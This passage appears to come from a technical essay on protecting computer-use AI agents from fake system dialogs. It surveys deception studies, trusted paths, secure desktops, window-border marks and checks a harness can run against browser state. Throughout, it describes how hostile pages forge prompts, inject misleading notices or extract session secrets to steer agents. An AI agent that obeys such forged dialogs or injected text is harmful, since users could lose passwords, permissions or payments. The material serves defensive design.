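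This makes the evaluator cautious, as a simplified case shows. If α is 1 and ineffective clicks are ignored, the expected reward for approving a click is γ(1 − p) − 10γp = γ(1 − 11p), where p is the probability that the click is deceptive. The expected reward is positive only if p is below 1/11, or about 9%.

In a second stage, another model summarises the evaluator's mistakes as written guidance. DUDE adds this guidance to the evaluator's instructions, so the system can improve without further changes to the evaluator's weights.

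DUDE was trained and tested on RUC, a set of 1,407 web screenshots labeled with the correct place to click. In 497 of them, a deceptive element is also labeled. Of these deceptive examples, 200 came from real websites and 297 were generated. The final test used 200 held-out tasks about news, bookings, shopping and software.

The main reported result is a 53.8% reduction in susceptibility to deception, but results for individual agents varied widely. UI-TARS-1.5-7B, an open model trained to operate interfaces, made a deceptive click in 23.5% of tasks without an evaluator. Adding an evaluator based on the same model cut that rate to 1.5% and raised the share of tasks completed from 43.5% to 58%. A smaller evaluator eliminated deceptive clicks, but completion fell to 35.5%, which suggests that it also blocked many useful actions.

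The other two agents rarely fell for the deceptions even without DUDE. GLM-4.6V-Flash made a deceptive click in eight tasks (4%) without DUDE and three (1.5%) with it. Without DUDE, it failed about 86.5% of the tasks by clicking on irrelevant parts of the page, so most of its improvement came from clicking more accurately. Zhang and colleagues also state a limit of three steps per task, yet they report some averages above 25.

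The training seems to have taught the evaluator something about deception. Removing the heavier penalty for approving a deceptive click raised the rate of such errors from 9.75% to 27.53%.

Even so, DUDE addresses a different question from the one raised by the grey box. The correct label in RUC always depends on whether a click serves the user's task, not on which program drew the target. Most of the deceptions in RUC are manipulative designs that the site openly displays as its own, such as false urgency or a misleading choice of buttons, although one category contains overlays that imitate the next step of the task. DUDE's results are evidence that training can help a model notice visible signs of deception, but the researchers did not test it on forged system dialogs that lack such signs.

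### A limit for any rule that uses only pixels

No amount of training helps when the picture contains no difference to learn. This can be put as an exact limit. Let G(x) be the probability of seeing screenshot x when a dialog is genuine, and F(x) the probability of seeing it when the dialog is fake. Let r(x) be the probability that a model accepts the dialog after seeing x. The gap between the two acceptance rates is then:

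P(accept | genuine) − P(accept | fake) = Σ r(x) · [G(x) − F(x)]

The sum runs over all possible screenshots. To make it as large as possible, the model should always accept when G(x) is greater than F(x) and never accept otherwise. The sum then equals the total variation distance between the two distributions, a standard measure of how much they differ:

TV(G, F) = ½ Σ |G(x) − F(x)|

This distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. No choice of r(x) can produce a larger gap, so the limit applies to every model, however capable.

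If the distance is 0.2, a model that accepts 95% of genuine dialogs must also accept at least 75% of the fakes. To accept only 10% of the fakes, a model would have to reject at least 70% of the genuine dialogs. If the fakes are exact copies, the distance is 0, and the model accepts both at the same rate.

An exact copy is hard to make because the fake has to match everything the screenshot shows, including the dialog's surroundings, across the range of computers the agent might use. A web page may not have access to the user's desktop theme, fonts or display scaling. But phishing kits already adapt their fake windows to the visitor's operating system and browser, and an attacker who needs only occasional success can accept a few visible mistakes.

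The distance limits how well a model can tell fake dialogs from genuine ones, but a model can perform far below that limit. The 2024 pop-ups looked nothing like legitimate dialogs, so the distance was probably close to 1, but the agents still clicked them most of the time. Training can help with that kind of failure because the difference is visible in the screenshot, but it can't help with an exact copy, which looks the same as the genuine dialog.

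Resizing or compressing a screenshot can't add information that distinguishes a real dialog from a fake one, so two identical images will stay identical. Shrinking can, however, remove a thin border or a small difference in lettering that separated the two. A harness that has to judge dialogs by appearance should therefore give the model a full-resolution view of them.

A model can also use its expectations about how common fakes are. Bayes' rule combines these expectations with the evidence in the picture:

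odds of genuine after seeing x = [G(x) / F(x)] × odds of genuine before

For an exact copy, the ratio in brackets is 1, so the screenshot doesn't change the odds. If one in a thousand similar dialogs is fake, a model that accepts them all will be right 99.9% of the time. That accuracy offers little protection on a hostile site, where the attacker decides when dialogs appear and all of them may be fake.

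### Evidence from context

A genuine dialog and a fake one that look the same may appear in different circumstances. If c is what the agent knows beyond the current screenshot x, the limit becomes the distance between the joint distributions of x and c for genuine and fake dialogs. Adding c cannot reduce this distance, and whether c increases it depends on how much of c the attacker can imitate.

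Position helps only with dialogs that extend beyond the page area. For other dialogs, the agent's preceding action may help. A browser normally opens a file picker after someone presses an upload button, so one that appears while the agent is reading an article is suspicious. An advertiser whose content sits in a separate embedded document usually can't detect clicks elsewhere on the page, and would have to guess when to show a fake. But the site's owner can use a script to draw a fake picker as soon as the agent presses the upload button, so timing doesn't help identify that fake.

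The user's task is harder for an outsider to imitate. In the 2024 pop-up study by Zhang and colleagues, the screenshot-only desktop agent clicked 93.3% of the time when the pop-up summarised the user's actual request. The rate fell to 53.9% when the pop-up instead used a model's guess at the request, based on what was on the screen. On the web tasks, the same change reduced the click rate from 62.1% to 8.0%.

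The model judging a dialog can use the task as evidence only if it knows what the task is. Some harnesses have one model plan the work and another carry out short instructions such as "type the username". Ding and colleagues tested how this affects a model's caution, using 43 OS-Blind tasks that Claude 4.5 Sonnet had previously refused when it received the user's request directly. When they ran these tasks again with the original request, Sonnet caused harm in 27.9% of them. When they replaced the request with the planner's list of subtasks, it caused harm in 79.1%. This suggests that a harness should pass the user's original request to any model that has to decide whether to trust something on the screen, though the experiment wasn't specific to fake dialogs.

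A hostile site can often work out the task as well. Someone who has chosen a flight and reached the passenger page almost certainly wants to buy a ticket. The site can wait until the agent presses Continue, then draw a fake login window or payment approval in the middle of the page. Its position, timing and request would all fit a genuine dialog. If the drawing is also an exact copy, the model can't tell it from a genuine dialog, and the harness has to get evidence from a source the site can't write to.

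## Reaching the real operating system: trusted paths and secure attention keys

Operating system designers faced this problem decades ago with fake login screens. On a shared computer, someone could leave a program running that drew a perfect copy of the login screen and recorded the next person's password. Users couldn't detect the copy by looking at it, so designers created the trusted path, a channel between a user and the operating system that other programs can't imitate or intercept.

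### A requirement from 1985

The US Department of Defense made the trusted path a formal requirement in its Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria (1985), which sorted systems into classes by strength of protection. In the criteria, a system's "trusted computing base" is all the hardware, firmware and software that enforces its security policy. The *Guide to Understanding I&A*, a 1991 companion on identification and authentication, quotes the requirement for two of the classes.

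In class B2, the trusted computing base had to offer a trusted path for login, and only the user could start it. Class B3 extended the path to any time a user needed to be sure of reaching the trusted computing base, such as when changing security level. The system could also start the path, for example to confirm that change. The path had to be "logically isolated and unmistakably distinguishable from other paths".

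The guide's reason for the requirement is that a program could pose as the trusted computing base and get the user to reveal a password. An ordinary login checks only the user's identity, but according to the guide, it is equally important that the user can be sure of the computer's identity.

The guide interprets class B3 as requiring a trusted path between the trusted computing base and an individual person, not a process or other "user-surrogates". A computer-use agent is a user-surrogate, so a developer can't assume that a mechanism designed to meet this requirement will also protect the agent.

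### Ctrl+Alt+Del in Windows

A secure attention sequence is a key combination that only the operating system can receive, and pressing it opens a trusted path. The European Patent Office published an early design in 1989 as *Un mécanisme d'une voie de sécurité pour un système opérationnel*. In that design, a user presses a single key before typing a password, to be sure of reaching the real login program.

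Windows uses Ctrl+Alt+Del. Microsoft describes the mechanism in its documentation for Winlogon, the program that manages signing in.

1. Winlogon registers the key combination with the system as it starts, before any other program can claim it.
2. Winlogon creates three desktops, which are separate sets of windows that share one physical screen, keyboard and mouse. One holds Winlogon's own dialogs, one holds the user's programs, and one is for the screen saver.
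3. The user presses Ctrl+Alt+Del, and the system notifies Winlogon.
4. Winlogon switches the screen to its own desktop, where the user enters the password.

Suppose a malicious program fills the user's desktop with a copy of the sign-in screen. When the user presses Ctrl+Alt+Delete, the copy doesn't receive the keys, and Winlogon's desktop replaces it. The user then types the password into the real dialog. The defence works even if the two screens match pixel for pixel, because it depends on where the key press goes.

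The defence fails if the user doesn't press the keys, because the malicious program can show a password box as if the user had already pressed them. Microsoft's *Interactive logon*, a policy page for Windows 10 and 11, warns of this attack when describing a setting that lets people sign in without the key combination. Microsoft created the setting for users with certain physical impairments. Once it is on, the real password box also appears without a key press, so users have no reason to distrust a fake that does the same.

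### The Linux secure attention key

Linux has a secure attention key that kills a fake login program instead of switching away from it. In *Linux Secure Attention Key (SAK) handling*, Morton (2001) suggests that administrators assign the key to Ctrl+Alt+Pause. Only the superuser can change the combination. When someone presses it, the kernel kills every program that has the console open. The login prompt that then appears comes from init, the system's start-up process, according to kernel documentation quoted in *Login Spoofing*, a guide from the security-focused Linux distribution Kicksecure.

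Morton warns that pressing the key kills a running X server, the program that draws the graphical display, so a user would normally lose whatever was open there. It also kills background services that mistakenly keep the console open. As with Ctrl+Alt+Del, the protection depends on habit, and Morton writes that users need to learn to press the key before logging in.

### The secure desktop for elevation prompts

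Windows also protects some dialogs that appear after sign-in. When a program needs administrator rights, User Account Control asks the user for consent or a password in a dialog called an elevation prompt. Microsoft documents its settings in a series of pages titled *User Account Control*.

By default, Windows shows elevation prompts on the secure desktop, where only trusted processes under SYSTEM, a highly privileged Windows account, can run. Malware with only the user's ordinary privileges therefore can't draw over the prompt or press its buttons.

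Microsoft describes two attacks that this setting counters. In one, a fake prompt collects the user's password. In the other, a malicious program hides the real mouse pointer and draws a false one some distance away, so the user seems to be pointing at something harmless while the real pointer is over the Allow button. An agent that clicks by coordinates wouldn't follow the false pointer, but it could still fall for the fake prompt.

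The secure desktop keeps other programs away from a genuine prompt, but it doesn't stop a program from drawing a fake one on the ordinary desktop. *Asking for clear written documentation*, a post on a Microsoft developer blog, explains that Microsoft never recommended the Windows policy "Require trusted path for credential entry", whose name suggests a remedy. The post cites a talk in which Aaron Margosis, a specialist in Windows security settings, demonstrated how useless the policy is. A reader pointed out in the comments that the policy's description calls it a best practice.

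The US Defense Department's security configuration guide for Windows 11 still required secure-desktop prompts for administrators in its version of 19 May 2026, according to STIG Viewer's *User Account Control must prompt administrators for consent on the secure desktop* (2026).

An administrator can turn off the secure desktop, in which case every elevation prompt appears on the ordinary desktop. Another Windows setting lets UIAccess programs, which include accessibility software and Windows Remote Assistance, disable the secure desktop for elevation prompts. The prompts then appear on the user's ordinary desktop and in the remote helper's view of it.

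### Input between programs with different privileges

Before Windows Vista, any program on a user's desktop could control the windows of any other program there. A user with limited rights could therefore operate a privileged program's window and perhaps gain its privileges. Google's vulnerability research team, Project Zero (2026), recounts the history of this technique, called a shatter attack. User Account Control encouraged people to run programs with different privileges side by side, so Microsoft added User Interface Privilege Isolation (UIPI).

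UIPI relies on integrity levels, which Windows assigns to running programs. Microsoft describes the basic restriction: a program can't send messages to a program with higher privileges or install hooks in it, which are pieces of code that intercept events such as key presses. Microsoft applies a matching rule to SendInput, the Windows function for simulating clicks and keystrokes:

program p can send input to program q only if level(q) ≤ level(p)

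A harness running with ordinary privileges therefore can't click inside an administrator's window, even when the window is visible in the screenshot. SendInput fails then, but neither its return value nor the system's error code identifies UIPI as the cause. A harness that doesn't check the result could tell the model that the click went through. Microsoft's *UIPI issues with UI and browser automation actions* describes the same problem in Power Automate, the company's automation product, whose users may see only an error saying that some simulated input was not sent.

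A developer could get past the obstacle by running the harness as an administrator, but a misled model could then click in windows that UIPI would otherwise protect. UIAccess carries a similar risk because it lets a program cross the same boundary. Microsoft's Raymond Chen explains in *Why is it so hard to write a program that requires UI Access privilege?* (2012) that Windows therefore requires these programs to be digitally signed and installed in a protected folder.

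UIPI does not restrict programs at the same level, so it does not protect the harness from malware that runs with the user's privileges. It also restricts input but not drawing, so the hostile program in Xu's test could cover the whole screen without sending anything to the windows underneath.

### Why applications can't provide the path themselves

*The Inevitability of Failure* (1998), by Loscocco, Smalley and colleagues at the US National Security Agency, argued that applications cannot solve the problem without support from the operating system. By that argument, a developer who gives an agent harness its own distinctive confirmation dialog would still need that support.

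They argue that an application's security check depends on its own code, stored data and messages from other programs. Only the operating system can stop malicious software from tampering with the code and data, faking the messages or bypassing the check. If the operating system doesn't, the check can fail however carefully its author wrote it.

Loscocco and colleagues illustrate the point with a Java applet, a small program that a web page could load. The applet perfectly imitated a system dialog and could capture passwords and card numbers. Its discoverers proposed that each user decorate the genuine dialog with a complicated pattern. Loscocco and colleagues reject this as inadequate, because it only raises the sophistication an attacker needs. (Later designs with borders and shared secrets face the same objection.)

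Loscocco and colleagues write that Windows NT, an ancestor of current Windows, had a trusted path for signing in and changing a password, but that other trusted applications could not use it. They wanted administrators to be able to extend it to those applications. Windows has since given elevation prompts similar protection by showing them on the secure desktop. A harness can't simply place its own dialogs there, because only Windows processes can access it, according to Microsoft's *How User Account Control works*.

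Loscocco and colleagues also describe a "protected path", a channel that lets two programs verify each other's identity. They concede that applications could build one for communication within a single machine, but they prefer that the operating system provide it because the path's security would then be easier to verify. Windows NT let a service identify the program calling it but gave the caller no proof of the service's identity. A harness needs that proof when it queries the operating system about a dialog.

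The argument also applies when the model runs in a provider's data centre. The paper discusses Kerberos, a network login system whose servers have no trusted path to a user at an untrusted workstation. The servers can't distinguish the user's requests from those of malicious software on the same machine. A remote model is in a similar position because it receives information about the user's computer only through the harness. Improving the model does not help if malicious software has altered what the harness sends it.

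### When an agent presses the keys

Unlike a person's key presses, which start in hardware that the operating system controls, an agent's key presses pass through software, and where they end up depends on the harness. If the harness controls a browser through Playwright, Ctrl+Alt+Del goes to the web page as ordinary key events. A hostile page could detect that combination and draw a fake Windows sign-in screen, which the agent would then trust more than if it had never pressed the keys. On a virtual Linux display, keys that the harness sends to the display server also bypass the kernel's keyboard driver, so they don't trigger the secure attention key.

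Windows lets some programs trigger the real Ctrl+Alt+Delete sequence. According to Microsoft's *SendSAS function (sas.h)*, the caller must be a background service or a signed UIAccess program in a protected folder. The computer's policy must also permit simulated sequences. Bright Pattern, a supplier of remote-assistance software, tells customers that its Ctrl+Alt+Delete button works on Windows only after additional steps, including changing that policy.

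An agent that controls a remote computer deals with two operating systems, and a trusted path to one does not authenticate the other. Microsoft's remote desktop client has a separate property for the key sequence that opens the login screen on the server. The harness should use a similar dedicated command, because keys sent to the local machine may never reach the remote one.

Even a successful key press helps the agent very little, because it switches the screen to Winlogon's desktop, where a harness with ordinary privileges can't see or type anything useful. The harness could get around this by running as a privileged service, but then a model misled by an attacker could operate the computer's most sensitive dialogs. It is safer for the harness to pause and let a person press the keys.

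### An elevation prompt in a screenshot

The harness can also use the secure desktop to test for fakes. Microsoft restricts which processes can access the secure desktop, so a screenshot tool running as an ordinary program should not be able to capture it. Depending on the tool, the capture might fail, come back blank or repeat an older image. If an elevation prompt appears in such a screenshot, something on the ordinary desktop probably drew it.

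This is an inference, and it depends on how the harness captures the screen.

| Where the capture runs | Secure desktop on | Secure desktop off |
|---|---|---|
| In an ordinary program on the user's desktop | A visible elevation prompt is suspect | The prompt may be genuine or fake |
| Outside the computer, such as on the host of a virtual machine | The prompt may be genuine or fake | The prompt may be genuine or fake |

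The second row matters because developers often run agents in virtual machines. The host supplies the virtual screen, so a capture from the host can show anything Windows displays there, even the secure desktop. The UIAccess exception also weakens the test, because a remote-assistance session can bring genuine prompts back to the ordinary desktop.

A developer can check the inference on a disposable machine by starting a known program that requests administrator rights, leaving the prompt open and taking a screenshot in the usual way. The harness should also read the secure-desktop setting at the start of each session, since an administrator may have changed it. The test covers only Windows elevation prompts. File pickers and browser permission prompts normally appear on the ordinary desktop, and a Linux display like the one Anthropic describes has no Windows secure desktop.

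Developers of unattended agents may want to turn off the secure desktop so that the agent can answer elevation prompts itself. Doing so removes the protection that genuine prompts have from other programs, and the presence of a prompt in a screenshot no longer suggests that it is fake. If the agent needs a particular program with administrator rights, it is better to install or start that program before the session.

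### Asking the system which prompts are open

An agent needs an equivalent of the secure attention sequence that doesn't involve pressing keys or looking at the screen. For example, the harness could call the operating system to get a list of all its open prompts. This idea is inferred from the trusted-path requirement and the protected path, but neither the 1985 criteria nor Loscocco and colleagues propose it.

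For each prompt, the system would return an identifier, the type of request, the program that made it, the text and the available choices. It would also mark any words that the requesting program supplied, since the program could use them to mislead the model.

Let S be the set of system prompts that are open and R the set that the call returns. The system would have to guarantee two things:

S ⊆ R (the list leaves out no open prompt)  
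R ⊆ S (the list contains no invented prompt)

The list of prompts needs to be complete, because otherwise an empty answer would not show that a dialog in the screenshot is fake. Other programs also need to be unable to add entries, or an attacker could add one that matches a fake dialog. These guarantees can be limited to certain types of prompt, such as elevation requests, as long as the system states which types it covers.

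Suppose the grey box on the airline's page looks like a prompt for administrator approval. If the list covers elevation prompts and is empty, the box is not a genuine elevation prompt, and the harness can report this to the model. If the list contains one prompt, the box may still be fake, because a malicious program can request elevation while drawing a more reassuring version of the prompt on the ordinary desktop.

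The harness should therefore give the model the text from the list rather than relying on the text in the screenshot. If the user has authorised the request, the harness should send the answer to the operating system with the prompt's identifier. The agent then doesn't have to click anything in the screenshot, so an answer meant for the system can't go to a fake prompt. Permission to read the list should not include permission to answer prompts, because a harness only needs to read the list to detect fakes.

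The system also has to verify that the call comes from the harness, and the harness has to verify that the answer comes from the system. Each answer should carry a number that changes whenever a prompt opens or closes, so the harness can detect whether the list of open prompts changed while it was taking the screenshot. If the call fails or times out, the harness should treat the dialog's status as unknown, because reading a missing answer as an empty list would make a genuine prompt look fake.

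Finally, the harness itself has to be protected from the attacker. UIPI does not separate programs at the same integrity level, so malware in the user's session might interfere with the harness after it has received a correct answer. Running the harness under a different account, or outside the virtual machine where the agent works, would make this harder. A harness outside the virtual machine would still need an authenticated connection to the operating system inside it, and an attacker who controlled that operating system could falsify the list.

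## Marking genuine windows with borders, labels and shared secrets

A window system can also mark genuine windows by drawing a border or label where applications can't write. The border is visible for as long as the window is open, whereas a secure attention key helps only when someone presses it. An attacker may still be able to draw the same pixels somewhere else.

### Borders drawn by the window system

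*Design of the EROS Trusted Window System* (Shapiro, Vanderburgh and colleagues, 2004) describes the display server, a small program that controlled the screen, keyboard and mouse in EROS, a research operating system. The server drew every window's title bar and border, and applications drew only what was inside. The server used one built-in font for titles because an application that chose its own font could change what a title appeared to say.

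Shapiro and colleagues concede that an application can forge any label the server puts on a border by drawing a fake window inside its own real one. Dimming inactive windows doesn't prevent this, because the application can dim the rest of its own window to match.

The display server gave the window in use a bright border, dimmed all the others, and reserved a band at the bottom of the screen for its own labels. An application could still draw a fake border, but it couldn't remove the real one or write in the band. Programs that handled passwords, encryption passphrases and logins got stronger marks. When one of them was active, a red overlay covered every other window and the band changed its appearance.

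The design relies on those programs to identify themselves truthfully. It also depends on the display server, which had fewer than 4,500 lines of code, and on the shell that starts the user's applications.

Few programs needed special marks because EROS made many fakes useless. An application could draw a perfect copy of the file-saving dialog, but only the genuine dialog had permission to access the user's files. The paper has little evidence on whether people notice the marks. In its only usability test, which the researchers call very informal, a developer's four-year-old son drew a picture in a paint program.

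Filyanov, Nas and colleagues note in *On the Usability of Secure GUIs* that most secure GUI designs reserve part of the screen to identify the application in use.

### Coloured frames in Qubes OS

Qubes OS is a desktop operating system that divides a user's programs among virtual machines called qubes. Each qube has a colour. For example, a word processor might run in a blue "work" qube and a browser for casual use in a red "untrusted" one. A window manager in a privileged domain called dom0 draws a frame in the qube's colour around each window. The window's title starts with the qube's name.

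According to Qubes OS's *GUI virtualization*, the frames are meant to stop one qube from collecting a password by drawing a window that seems to belong to another. The window manager ignores menus and similar small windows, so another trusted program, the GUI daemon, draws a two-pixel frame inside each of them.

Dividing the work between two programs led to flaws. Qubes OS's *Qubes Security Bulletin 072* (2021) describes cases in which the window manager and the GUI daemon disagreed about a window's type, so neither drew a frame. A malicious virtual machine could open such a window, draw a fake frame in a more trusted colour along its inside edge, and ask for a passphrase. It could also cover a genuine frame with a child window painted a different colour. A few weeks later, *QSB-073* (2021) reported a race condition in the same mechanism. The earlier *Qubes Security Bulletin #39* (2018) described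 how a virtual machine could produce a window with white borders instead of its assigned colour.

The frame also identifies only the virtual machine. If the travel agent's browser runs in a red qube, the airline's page, the advertisement on it and the browser's own permission prompt all appear inside the same red frame. *Trusted Paths for Browsers* (Ye and Smith, 2002) made this objection to the compartmented mode workstation, an older system that labelled windows by security level. A browser would run at one level, so everything it displayed would have the same label.

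### Browser borders that change

Ye and Smith had already built a fake browser window that worked against Netscape 4 on Linux and Internet Explorer 5.5 on Windows 98. They first tried drawing over the real address bar and padlock, then opening a new window with some of the browser's controls turned off, but both attempts failed. When they turned off all the controls, their page could fill the window with copies of them.

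They model a browser as two functions. For a page P from a server A, content(P) is what the browser displays on the server's behalf, and status(P, A) is what it displays about the page, the server and the connection. Spoofing is possible when an attacker's page Q satisfies:

content(Q) ≈ status(P, A)

Here ≈ means that a person can't tell the two displays apart. Ye and Smith conclude that a defence must keep the outputs of the two functions visibly different. The status display must also never be empty, so that users can recognise an attempt to forge it.

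A fixed border doesn't distinguish genuine windows from fake ones. Ye and Smith considered a thick border in one colour for windows drawn entirely by the browser, and in another colour for windows with any content from a server. They abandoned the idea because a page could show a picture of a window with the trusted border.

The compartmented mode workstation countered nested fakes with a strip at the bottom of the screen that showed the colour of the window in focus. A fake window's border wouldn't match the strip. But the user had to click the suspicious window before comparing the colours, and Ye and Smith thought that was too late. It would be too late for an agent as well, since its click might already have pressed the attacker's button.

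Their own design, the synchronized random dynamic boundary, doesn't need a click. As Line of Trust summarises it, the window borders change at random and a separate reference window changes in step with them. A page that draws its own border can't predict the next change. Line of Trust noted two practical problems in 2017. The border and the reference would both have to stay visible in full-screen mode, and Firefox stopped scripts in inactive windows, which would freeze the reference.

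Another difficulty is that a screenshot shows only a single moment. If the border switches at random between two styles, a fake border drawn without access to the reference will match it in one screenshot half the time. Over ten independent changes, the chance of matching every time falls to (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. A harness using this design would need to take several screenshots before each decision, each capturing the border and reference at the same instant.

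### Shared secret images

Dhamija and Tygar's dynamic security skins (2005) rely on an image that the attacker doesn't have. Dhamija and Tygar start from a property of ordinary computers that they call general-purpose graphics. CommerceNet, an electronic-commerce organisation, summarised this property as a phishing site's ability to display anything that a legitimate site can.

In *Security Skins*, Schneier describes a scheme in which the browser has a special window for entering usernames and passwords. A photograph, either chosen by the user or assigned at random, appears across the window and its text boxes. The user types a password only if that photograph appears.

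The scheme also helps the user check the website. After a successful login exchange, the server and the browser each compute the same abstract image, or "skin". According to the consultancy Galexia (2007), the browser shows its skin in the password window, the server shows its own in the web page, and the user checks whether they match. The user has little to remember, since one photograph and one password work for every participating site. But the user still has to notice when the photograph is missing or the skins differ.

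### What people did when the image was missing

Several banks used a simpler shared secret. A customer chose an image, and the bank's site displayed it above the password box at each login. The bank told customers not to enter their passwords if the image was missing. *The Emperor’s New Security Indicators* (Schechter, Dhamija and colleagues, 2007) tested whether customers followed that advice.

Researchers gave 67 customers of one bank a series of online banking tasks. Software on each laptop altered the bank's pages to show a clearer sign of an attack at each login. It first removed the indicators of a secure connection, then replaced the customer's image with a notice that the bank was upgrading the feature, and finally replaced the password page with a full-page warning copied from Internet Explorer 7. Some participants used their own accounts, and others played a customer using a test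 account.

| Sign of attack | Own-account users who entered a password | All participants who entered a password |
|---|---|---|
| Secure-connection indicators removed | 27 of 27 | 63 of 63 |
| Personal image replaced by a notice | 23 of 25 | 58 of 60 |
| Full-page warning | 8 of 22 | 30 of 57 |

The totals fall because the researchers excluded people whose responses they couldn't confirm. Everyone saw the signs in the same order, so the study can't show how well each would have worked alone. Telling role-players that their character cared about password security made no difference in the image test, where all 17 people in that group entered the password.

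The image may even have made one participant less careful. He said he ignored the browser's warning because he had seen the correct image. The researchers also had to turn away eleven of the bank's customers who didn't know about the image feature or had never used it.

Schechter and colleagues note that an attacker who relays the login between the customer and the bank can obtain the genuine image and display it instead of removing it.

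*Studying the Effectiveness of Security Images*, a later study of 482 people, found that 73% entered their password after the image and caption disappeared. Paying participants more or drawing more attention to security did not change how well the images worked. Both studies tested images displayed by a website, so they don't measure how people respond to a border drawn by the operating system. But that border would also fail if people didn't notice when it was missing.

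### Marks in an agent's screenshot

A harness can check every screenshot for a mark without the lapses of attention that people have. Relying on the model to read the mark is less reliable, because the model processes it as one more pattern in the image. An attacker could also show the model a notice, like the one in the bank study, claiming that the usual marks are temporarily unavailable. This would be an indirect prompt injection, and the model might treat the notice as true.

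The marked regions in ScienceBoard's screenshots don't show which program drew each part. A harness could add marks that do, or send that information as data alongside the image.

| Method | What an attacker must know or control to forge it |
|---|---|
| The same border in every session | The border's appearance, which anyone can copy from one screenshot |
| A secret mark that changes each session | That session's secret, obtained through a leak or a guess |
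| A list of region coordinates sent beside the image | The harness, its connection to the model, or the system data used to build the list |

A fixed border is the weakest marker because an attacker can install the same harness, take a screenshot and copy the border into a web page. The copy should work against every user of that harness.

A session secret prevents this kind of copying as long as attackers can't learn it. If the harness draws the mark on the live display, any program that can capture the screen can read it. The harness can avoid this by adding the mark only to the copy of the screenshot that goes to the model. A web page could still trick the model into revealing the secret, for example with a form field labeled "session code", so the harness should block any attempt to type the secret.

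The attacker can also guess. Suppose the harness gives each of a border's four sides one of eight colours, chosen at random for the session. There are 8⁴ = 4,096 possible borders, so a single guess has about a 0.024% chance of success. If a page shows 100 fake dialogs with different borders during one session, its chance rises to 100/4,096, or about 2.4%. An attacker who makes one guess in each of 1,000 separate sessions has this chance of matching at least one border:

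1 − (1 − 1/4,096)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 21.7%

These figures assume that the model compares the borders exactly. If it also accepts a border with one wrong side, 1 + (4 × 7) = 29 borders will pass, and a single guess succeeds about 0.7% of the time. A longer secret is much harder to guess. An eight-character code drawn from 32 symbols has about 1.1 trillion possibilities. However, the model still has to read it accurately, and if the code leaks, an attacker can use it as easily as a shorter one.

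Having the harness do the comparison itself would be pointless, because it must identify the genuine regions before it can mark them. It can send the model a list of those regions instead.

For the full-screen browser on the 1920-by-1080 desktop described earlier, the list might be:

| Columns | Rows | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1919 | 0–119 | Browser controls |
| 0–1919 | 120–1039 | Page area; the page or a browser prompt |
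| 0–1919 | 1040–1079 | Desktop taskbar |

The page can add any border, padlock or label to a dialog inside its area without changing the list. The list's entry for that area also allows for a browser prompt, because labeling the whole area "page content" could cause a genuine prompt to be rejected. A more precise label would need evidence from the browser.

Ye and Smith's rule that the status display must never be empty applies here too. Each pixel should belong to exactly one region, and the harness should label a region "unknown" if it can't establish the source. If the list of regions left out some pixels, the model would have to infer their source from appearance.

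The harness must also send the list in its own field, separate from anything the page can write. Otherwise, a page could display its own list of coordinates in the screenshot. It could also put "system dialog" in its title, which the harness might copy into the real list, so the source labels should not include titles or other text from the page. To confirm that the underlying data came from the real window system, the harness would need something like the check in EROS, which let an application verify that the object it used to create windows belonged to the display server.

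A model can ignore a list as easily as a border, but the harness can enforce the list in code. It could require each click to include the expected source, such as "browser controls" or "page content", and look up the region at the chosen coordinates in the list. If the expected source is browser controls but the coordinates lie in the page area, the harness can block the click without analyzing the screenshot. If a list entry covers more than one possible source, the harness would need further evidence before allowing a sensitive action.

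Drawing the regions on the screenshot may still help a model that struggles to relate coordinates to what it sees, but the harness should keep using the list for its own checks. It must also adjust click coordinates for any change in the image's size. If it adds a ten-pixel margin on every side to hold labels, for example, it must subtract ten from both coordinates of each click, or the agent may press the wrong button.

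## Checking a dialog or address against the browser's own state

On the 1920-by-1080 desktop, the largest region in the harness's list could hold page content or a prompt the browser drew over the page. Its position doesn't show which, but the browser keeps a record of the prompts it has open. A harness can read much of this record through an automation interface, such as Playwright or Chrome's built-in debugging protocol. A web page can't forge the entries, although it supplies some of their text.

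### What the browser can report

The most basic item is the address of the top document, the page that fills the tab. The browser also lists the frames embedded in that page, each of which holds its own document. Chrome's debugging protocol gives an address and a security origin for each frame. The harness should use the origin because, as Ahn and Lee note, some documents inherit theirs. For example, a script can create an empty frame and write a login form into it. The frame's address is then "about:blank", which contains no host name, but its origin is that of the page that created it.

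The debugging protocol also reports whether a browser window is full screen, so the harness doesn't have to rely on a script in the page.

Playwright sends the harness an event when a script dialog opens. Pages use these plain boxes to show a message, ask a yes-or-no question, request a line of text or warn about unsaved changes. The event gives the dialog's type and its message, which is usually the site's own text. If the developer hasn't written a handler, Playwright dismisses the dialogs automatically. A handler has to accept or dismiss each dialog, because the page stays frozen until it does.

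Playwright also has an event for file choosers. When the harness listens for it, Playwright intercepts the page's request and the harness supplies the files directly. The operating system's file picker never opens, so a file picker in a screenshot of that page is suspect.

Permission requests are harder to check because Playwright has no event for them. But Chrome's debugging protocol lets the harness set many permissions to "granted" or "denied" in advance, so the browser doesn't need to show a prompt. If the harness has denied access to the user's location, a box requesting it is probably fake. Developers who build their own browser can read pending requests from its internal code.

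### The check in order

1. Read the state. The harness records the top document's address and origin, the origin and position of each frame, the open tabs and windows, the full-screen setting, and any open dialogs, file choosers or permission requests. It takes the screenshot and reads the state again. If anything has changed, it starts over.
2. List the apparent browser elements. The model names everything in the screenshot that looks as if the browser drew it, such as an address bar, a permission prompt or a pop-up window.
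3. Match each of these to a reported item of the same kind. The origin must also agree, as must the position if the browser reports one. Each reported item can match only one element.
4. Treat any element without a match as page content.
5. Answer matched dialogs and permission requests with a command to the browser instead of a click.

The number of prompts matters in step 3. If the screenshot shows two permission prompts and the browser reports one, at least one is fake. The harness may not be able to tell which, but it doesn't need to, because a command reaches the genuine prompt either way.

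Step 2 is the weak point because a model that overlooks an element won't submit it for matching. The harness can reduce this risk by giving the model separate actions for answering dialogs and permission requests, and making those actions fail when nothing is open. It can also block ordinary clicks while a genuine prompt is open. A model that is fooled by a fake "Allow" button can then only click on the page.

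Step 4 is reliable only for the kinds of element that the browser always reports. For example, a desktop screenshot might show a genuine offer to save a password, which Playwright doesn't report. Treating that offer as page content would be a false rejection, though usually a harmless one.

Suppose the travel agent is on the passenger page at airline.example. The table shows how the check would handle several things it might see.

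| In the screenshot | In the browser's report | Conclusion | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| The grey permission box | No open request | Page content | Give it no more trust than the rest of the page |
| The grey permission box | A location request from airline.example | A genuine request exists, but the box may be a copy | Deny the request by command, since the booking doesn't need it |
| A Google sign-in window with its own address bar | One tab and no other windows | Page content | Enter no password |
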